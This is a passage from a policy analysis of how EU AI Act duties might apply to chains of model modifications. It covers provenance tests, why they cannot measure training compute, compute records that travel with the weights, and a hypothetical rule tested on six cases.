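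The original developer can run a more rigorous test if it kept a record of the order of its training data. Language models tend to predict text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on, and fine-tuning doesn't erase this difference. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, measured how well more than 40 fine-tuned models predicted samples of the base model's training data, then correlated this with the order in which the base model had seen the samples. Because the developer had shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model could match the order only by chance, so the false-alarm rate is known exactly. In all but six cases, the probability of so strong a match arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million. In three of the weakest results, the changes that let the model escape detection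 had also made it much worse at predicting ordinary text.

The test also showed that Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model, was almost certainly trained on a different version of the dataset from the one named in its documentation. Developers can therefore declare a wrong history without intending to deceive anyone. The main obstacle to wider use of the test is that developers rarely publish their training data, let alone its order. They could, however, run the test themselves or release the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

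A merged model may have several ancestors, so a regulator that stops at the first match may miss others. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a procedure that takes a list of candidate models and returns a set of likely ancestors, limiting the chance of leaving out any true ancestor on the list. It can't identify ancestors that aren't on the list.

### Why descent doesn't reveal compute

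None of these tests measures how much training took place between two models. Zhu and colleagues got a p-value too small to represent both for ordinary chat versions of Llama 2 and for Llemma, which was trained on 750 billion extra tokens. Their test detects whether the units keep their original order, which they do after both light and heavy training.

The distance between two sets of weights isn't a reliable measure of compute either. A developer can move the weights a long way with a few large adjustments, or train for weeks with small adjustments that partly cancel out. Merging two models or adding random noise changes the weights with almost no compute. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into generating attempts, and two runs that generate very different numbers of attempts could end with similar weights.

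A positive result from a question-based test can't show that the older model's compute belongs in the total. Zhang and colleagues count distilled models as related to their source, but the EU guidelines exclude the source model's training compute from a distilled model's total. A regulator would need other evidence to know whether the developer copied the older model's weights or only trained the new model on its answers.

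The tests are more useful for checking the history a company declares. If the company says it trained a model from scratch but the weights match another developer's, the regulator knows which records to ask for.

### A compute record that travels with the weights

A record attached to the model's weights could supply the missing compute figures. Whoever trains a model would add an entry and pass the whole record on. Each entry would need to identify the starting model or models, the date, the developer, the training compute and any compute used to generate data, if the rules count it. The record should list every run separately so that the compute for a merged model's shared base isn't counted twice.

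Each entry could include a cryptographic hash of the finished weights, which is a short code calculated from the file. The code changes if anyone alters a single number in the weights, so it would tie the entry to one version of the model, but it wouldn't show that the compute figure was true.

Only the developer that did the training can write the entry, but software could automate most of the work. Laufer and colleagues found that about 30% of derivative models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated", apparently produced by the tools people use for fine-tuning. These tools already have the parameter and token counts, so they could fill in an estimate using the standard formula at almost no cost to a small developer. Adding up entries needn't make the total less accurate, because if every entry is within the 30% margin that the Commission allows, so is the sum.

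Checking the entries would require evidence from several companies. Suppose an entry gives 4 × 10^23 FLOP for a run, while the cloud invoice shows 2.7 million hours on A100 chips. Together, these figures would mean the chips ran at about 13% of their peak speed, so the regulator could ask what else they were used for. A weight test could check the declared parent, and a fine-tuning service could confirm the runs it carried out. Someone who trained on their own chips and reported too little would be much harder to catch.

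Developers might also drop the record when they publish a new version. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the licence terms. Laufer and colleagues found that when derivatives of Gemma change licence, they most often switch to the Apache or MIT licence, neither of which contains such conditions. If a duty to pass on a compute record existed only in a licence, developers would probably drop it in the same way. A hub could enforce the duty better by refusing any upload that named a parent model but had no compute entry, though this would also give uploaders a reason not to name the parent.

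### What a missing entry should imply

Hacker and Holweg propose two voluntary central databases. Providers would deposit reference copies of their original models in the first, which is practical because the files range from gigabytes to terabytes. Companies that modify models would describe the main features of their versions in the second. The EU already has a database under Article 71 of the AI Act, but it covers high-risk AI systems and holds only descriptions of them.

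The first database is mainly meant to settle whether the original model or a later change caused a harm. If the original model is missing from the database, Hacker and Holweg would have courts presume that its provider was at fault or that the provider's product was defective. The provider could rebut this presumption with verifiable documents or by showing evidence to a neutral third party in confidence. They think it would need new legislation.

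Stored originals would give regulators the reference versions they need for comparing behaviour, but the proposal does less to prevent splitting. The presumption falls on the original provider, who may have had no part in the later steps, and nothing happens to a modifier who doesn't register. A company that splits its training to avoid legal duties is unlikely to volunteer a description of each step. To help regulators add up the compute used across steps, the second database would have to be compulsory above some amount of compute and record each version's parent and training compute.

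Even then, some entries would be missing, and the regulator's assumptions about them could decide a case. Suppose a base model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the record shows a first and a third modification of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP each, but nothing for the second. If the regulator counts the missing step as zero, the total is 8.4 × 10^24. If it assumes the step used one third of the base model's compute, the total is 1.04 × 10^25, and the model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

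The higher assumption is fair if the same company took all three steps, because that company can produce its own records and would otherwise gain by losing them. It is much harsher if an unrelated developer took the second step and disappeared. The last developer can't supply the missing figure and would face systemic-risk duties because of another developer's omission. In that case, the regulator would do better to treat the missing figure as a reason to test the finished model.

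## A combined rule tried on hard cases

Even complete records would change little by themselves, because no EU rule adds up a downstream modifier's changes. The hypothetical rule below would add them up. It is for testing whether the tools borrowed from other fields work together.

1. A modifier becomes a model's provider once its own changes since the last assessed version add up to more than a third of the original base model's training compute. For an ordinary model, full documentation counts as an assessment. If there is no assessed version, the count starts at the base model.
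2. Companies under common control count as one modifier, together with their contractors and anyone who shares their plan.
3. Anyone who modifies and releases a model with more than 10^25 FLOP behind it takes on the systemic-risk duties, even if others did most of the training. Modifiers whose own changes come to less than 5% of the base model's compute are exempt.
4. A modifier with reason to suspect a dangerous change must test its model, however little compute it used. If a dangerous ability has risen by more than five points since the last assessed version, the modifier takes on the systemic-risk duties.
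5. Regulators disregard any division of the work that has no objective reason.
6. Every modifier adds its compute to a record and passes the record on. Someone who relies on a false record in good faith has no extra duties until they learn of the mistake.

The one-third count covers only the modifier's own work, because a company can't document strangers' training. It can test a finished model, though, so the 10^25 count covers everyone's work. "Reason to suspect" adapts a test by Williams and colleagues. A modifier would have such a reason if it had knowingly weakened the model's safeguards, if the original developer had warned against the change, or if the model had become much better at tasks used in high-risk fields.

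### Six cases

The base model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, except in the last two cases.

| Case | Who is responsible under the rule |
|---|---|
| One firm releases five planned versions, each adding 20% of the base | The firm becomes a provider with the second version and takes on systemic-risk duties with the fourth |
| Two sister companies take turns, each adding 20% | The group, from the same versions |
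| Ten strangers on a hub each add 7% | The tenth takes on systemic-risk duties, and the others only add to the record |
| A small firm adds 1% to a model that strangers have brought to 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP | Nobody |
| Someone merges two descendants of a 7 × 10^24 base, which strangers had trained with another 1.8 × 10^24 and 1.7 × 10^24 | Nobody, unless the person has reason to suspect a dangerous change |
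| A developer distils a model that took 2 × 10^25 into a new one, using 5.8 × 10^23 | The developer, but only as an ordinary provider |

The planned releases are the easiest case. The first two versions together add 40% of the base model's compute, which makes the firm a provider, and the fourth brings the total to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP. The firm's plans affect only when it must notify the Commission. The current text of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives a provider two weeks to do so after learning that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP. If the board approved all five versions at the start, the firm already knows its model will pass that threshold when it becomes a provider. If the board approves one version at a time, the firm learns this when the board approves the fourth.

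The count could still miss a crossing of the threshold if estimates are loose. The Commission allows a 30% margin, so the firm could honestly estimate its total after the fifth version at 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.2 × 10^25, and it would never appear to have crossed the threshold.

In the case of the sister companies, the company that releases the second version might have no money or staff, so the parent should also be responsible for meeting the duties. Williams and colleagues describe a similar loophole, in which a developer that may not train on certain data sets up a subsidiary to do it. They suggest holding responsible whoever has ultimate economic authority over the work. This would also help with a parent that owns 49% of each company, which a fixed 50% ownership test misses. However, the regulator would have to prove the parent's influence, and two companies that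 only share a large investor would probably still count separately.

The ten strangers bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the tenth has spent only about $290,000 on training, but it now has to evaluate and secure the model and report serious incidents. Before starting, it could see from the record that the total was already 9.78 × 10^24 FLOP, so it could do about half its planned training and stay below the threshold.

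The rule fails if the strangers take smaller steps. If each adds 4%, the seventeenth takes the model past 10^25, but all seventeen are exempt. The Act may not cover hobbyists at all, because it applies only to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity".

The rule exempts the small firm by design, because its 1% costs about $42,000. A larger developer would be responsible if it had arranged for the small firm to take the last step. Otherwise, nobody has to assess the model, even though it has passed the systemic-risk threshold. The AI Office could learn of this from the record and test the model itself, with or without independent experts. But under Article 93, the Commission asks providers to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and this model has no provider with systemic-risk duties.

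The 5% exemption also protects firms less when the base model is small. For a base of 10^24 FLOP, it covers about $35,000 worth of training. A fixed minimum of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $350,000, would exempt more firms. But 19 unrelated firms could then take that base past 10^25 FLOP without anyone becoming responsible, compared with at least 181 under the 5% exemption.

The merged model's cumulative compute is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, but the merge itself used almost none, so the person who merged the models is exempt. If one firm had trained both descendants, its own changes would total 50% of the base and it would be a provider. When someone merges other people's models and the result crosses 10^25 FLOP, the rule should also require them to test it against the last assessed version that both parents descend from. Automatically making them a provider would be too harsh, because a merge can leave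 a model almost unchanged.

The rule does worst on the distilled copy. Its developer already has a provider's ordinary duties, because it built a new general-purpose model with more than 10^23 FLOP. But the new weights have no earlier version, so there are no changes to add up and no assessed version to compare them with. Comparing the copy with the older model wouldn't help, because the copy is probably no more capable. The regulator would instead have to ask whether the copy matches the abilities that made the older model a systemic risk. The regulator could rarely disregard the distillation, since developers have a good reason to want a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

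### Should the law regulate modifiers directly?

Williams and colleagues recommend starting instead with voluntary guidance for everyone and binding rules for the original developers of powerful models, who would have to reduce the risks from later modifications. Governments would monitor modifiers and impose duties on some of them only if serious harm continued.

They have practical reasons for this order. High compliance costs could keep small modifiers out of the market, and others might ignore the rules, expecting not to be caught. Few people can write a good safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, and standards might fall if many more companies needed one. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, though they note that news reports usually cover the misuse and not whether anyone had modified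 the model.

Original developers could refuse to let customers fine-tune a model with more than, say, 10% of its original training compute, or run additional checks before allowing it. They could vet customers before giving them access, monitor training data, and cut off customers who break the rules. They could also leave a safety margin in their own risk assessments for the changes they expect others to make.

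These tools would work fairly well against splitting if the original developer runs the fine-tuning service, because the developer can see every run. The 10% limit would have to apply to each customer's total across all runs, since a customer could otherwise divide the work. Vetting would make it harder for customers to come back under another name. A safety margin would also have to account for repeated modifications, because a margin large enough for one may be too small for five in a row.

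Upstream rules have drawbacks as well. A developer that is responsible for its customers' changes may prohibit most of them. This would hurt the businesses that adapt models for hospitals or banks, and it would strengthen the largest laboratories. Monitoring could also mean storing customers' data for long periods.

Most of these tools don't work for open models, because the developer can't block a change or find out about it. The alternative is a contract, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises providers to require licensees to report modifications, submit to audits and cover any fines they cause. But under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that restricts modification isn't free and open-source unless the restrictions are proportionate safety terms, so a developer that added such conditions could lose its exemption from some documentation duties.

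Orrick also reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible for other people's changes below the one-third criterion. This is doubtful, because the European Commission treats later work as part of a model's lifecycle if the provider does it or has it done, but says that "different considerations apply" when someone else modifies the model. Orrick's advice to modifiers is safer: they should keep a continuous record of their changes, because the guidelines leave unclear whether successive changes are counted together.

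If original developers can't control an open model, regulators can either place duties on those who modify it or place duties on no one. Williams and colleagues outline a narrow set of duties for modifiers. Modifiers with reason to suspect an unacceptable risk would register with the authorities and show either that the risk was acceptable or that they had reduced it. Heavy use of compute could be one warning sign, perhaps starting at 10% of the threshold for regulating original models.

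The sketch by Williams and colleagues has two gaps that matter for chains of modifications. It covers only changes to models that are already regulated, so if regulation began at 10^25 FLOP, someone could take a model from 9 × 10^24 FLOP to well above the threshold without being covered. They also don't specify whether to add up a modifier's successive changes. They call compute limits "somewhat gameable" because a developer can stop just below one.

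Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, object to relying on compute at all, arguing that distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models are making it a poor proxy for risk and that the AI Office should reconsider the thresholds. Their paper had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, among others, though the views are the writers' own. They propose that everyone in the supply chain share information about risks and incidents after release. The compute record and the behavioural test would fit that approach better than the two compute thresholds. The distilled copy supports their criticism, but the five planned releases show that without a compute count, regulators would lose a measure that lets a firm calculate its position before it trains anything.

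Other groups want conflicting things. The civil-society groups that wrote to EU leaders in 2026 wanted the authorities to check companies' compute declarations, and a record would make those checks easier. EU legislators took small firms' complaints seriously enough that year to extend some concessions to somewhat larger companies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that these "small mid-caps" face similar administrative burdens. Open-model developers can point to the Act's recitals, which say that open models support research and growth. They would have good reason to oppose any rule that made building on a public model riskier than renting a closed one.

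Part of this dispute depends on facts that nobody is collecting. Williams and colleagues want governments to investigate whether harms came from modified models before regulating modifiers, but investigators often won't be able to tell without a record of a model's history. EU food law requires a food business to know who supplied a product and which businesses it sold it to, so inspectors can trace contamination one company at a time. A modest version of this rule for AI could require modifiers of open models to name the model they started from, though they can't know who downloads their versions. Williams and colleagues count registration and documentation among the lighter duties, and say these would help regulators decide whether stricter ones are necessary.

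### Who would have more work

The record-keeping duty would affect the most people. Laufer and colleagues found about 191,000 declared fine-tuning links on Hugging Face. This is a rough upper limit for that hub, because many of the models are too small to count as general-purpose and many of the developers don't operate commercially. The figure excludes models that companies never upload. The duty would also affect many customers of fine-tuning services. By late 2023, more than 18,000 organisations used Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows modifications. Such services could create their customers' records automatically.

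If each of the 191,000 entries took ten minutes, they would take about 32,000 hours in total, or roughly a year's work for 19 people. Tracing earlier changes would take much longer. About 41,000 of the models came from a parent that someone had already fine-tuned, and if the developer of each one spent a day looking for missing records, that would take about 330,000 hours. These times are assumptions, but they suggest that the rule should require developers to record their own work and pass on the records they received, without making them reconstruct missing ones.

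Few modifiers would newly become providers because of the one-third count. A company making typical 1% updates would need 34 of them to reach one-third. Firms that repeatedly make large updates, such as AI companies building products on open models, are the most likely to reach it. The 10^25 test would affect even fewer modifiers, because the total must cross the threshold and the modifier's own share must be at least 5%.

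The behavioural test could affect far more people if the law applied it carelessly. Suppose all 191,000 models had to take one test of a dangerous ability, at the usual 95% level. Even if none had changed, about 4,800 would show a significant rise by chance. Limiting the test to modifiers with reason to suspect a problem avoids most of these false positives, but the rule then misses dangerous changes that nobody expected.

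A new provider's duties depend on how it releases the model. If it gives away an ordinary open model, it mainly needs a copyright policy and a training summary. If it sells access, it also needs the technical documentation. A firm outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the documents for ten years.

Small providers also face a high maximum fine. For many other breaches of the Act, Article 99 limits a small firm's fine to a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. But the Commission fines model providers under Article 101, where the higher figure applies. If more small firms became providers, legislators would have a good reason to extend the lower limit to them.

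### Three routes to adoption in the EU

The Commission could revise its guidelines, adopt a delegated act (a binding measure that fills in or updates details of a law), or propose an amendment to the AI Act.

| Part of the rule | Revised guidelines | Delegated act | Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up a modifier's own changes and those of connected companies | Yes, as the Commission's interpretation | No | Yes |
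| Making a modifier responsible when the total crosses 10^25 | Yes, as in the April 2025 draft | No, though it can move the threshold | Yes |
| Behavioural test | As evidence of a significant change | As a benchmark for classifying models | Yes |
| Disregarding splits without an objective reason | Yes, but fines would be hard to defend | No | Yes |
| Protecting reliance on a record | As a policy on fines | No | Yes |
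| Requiring records from modifiers who aren't providers | No | No | Yes |

Revising the guidelines is the fastest route. The European Commission opened its consultation on the current version on 22 April 2025 and approved the text on 18 July, less than three months later. It can amend or withdraw the guidelines whenever experience or technology makes that necessary. One new sentence could define "the modification" as everything a company and its affiliates have done to a model since the last assessed version.

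But a court could reject the Commission's reading and rule that such a company isn't a provider under the Act. The Commission also can't use guidelines to impose duties on anyone the Act doesn't cover, such as a modifier who stays below the threshold or a hub that hosts the files.

A delegated act binds companies, but the Commission can use it only for the subjects the AI Act lists. Under Article 51(3), the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks for deciding which models pose systemic risk. A different threshold wouldn't stop splitting, because developers could stay below the new one too. Benchmarks would help more, particularly with distilled models. Under Article 53, the Commission can also specify how providers calculate certain figures in their documentation and change what the documentation must contain, so it could probably require them to list a model's parents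 and the compute for each training run. But providers of ordinary open models don't have to prepare this documentation, so most models on a hub would still have no record.

The Commission can't use any of these powers to decide when a modifier becomes a provider. The one-third criterion exists only in the guidelines, so a delegated act on thresholds can't change it. The procedure also takes time, because the Commission must consult national experts, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, or six if either asks for an extension.

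An amendment could adopt the whole rule, including duties for hubs and cloud companies. It could also expressly ban splitting, as the Digital Markets Act does, which would give fines a clear legal basis. Parliament and the Council would have to agree on the text and could change or reject any part of it.

The 2026 amendment to the Act took only about eight months from proposal to publication. The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on 19 November 2025. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), members adopted their first amendments on 26 March and the agreed text on 16 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It mostly simplified the Act, and legislators wanted it in place before some of the original deadlines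 arrived. A proposal to give small developers new duties would probably meet more resistance and take longer.

The Commission could start with the guidelines, because the clearest gap concerns companies that modify the same model repeatedly, and those companies know what changes they have made. It could ask for the record-keeping duty when legislators next revise the Act. Until then, it would rely on such companies to count their own changes honestly, and it would mostly miss changes made by a series of unrelated developers.
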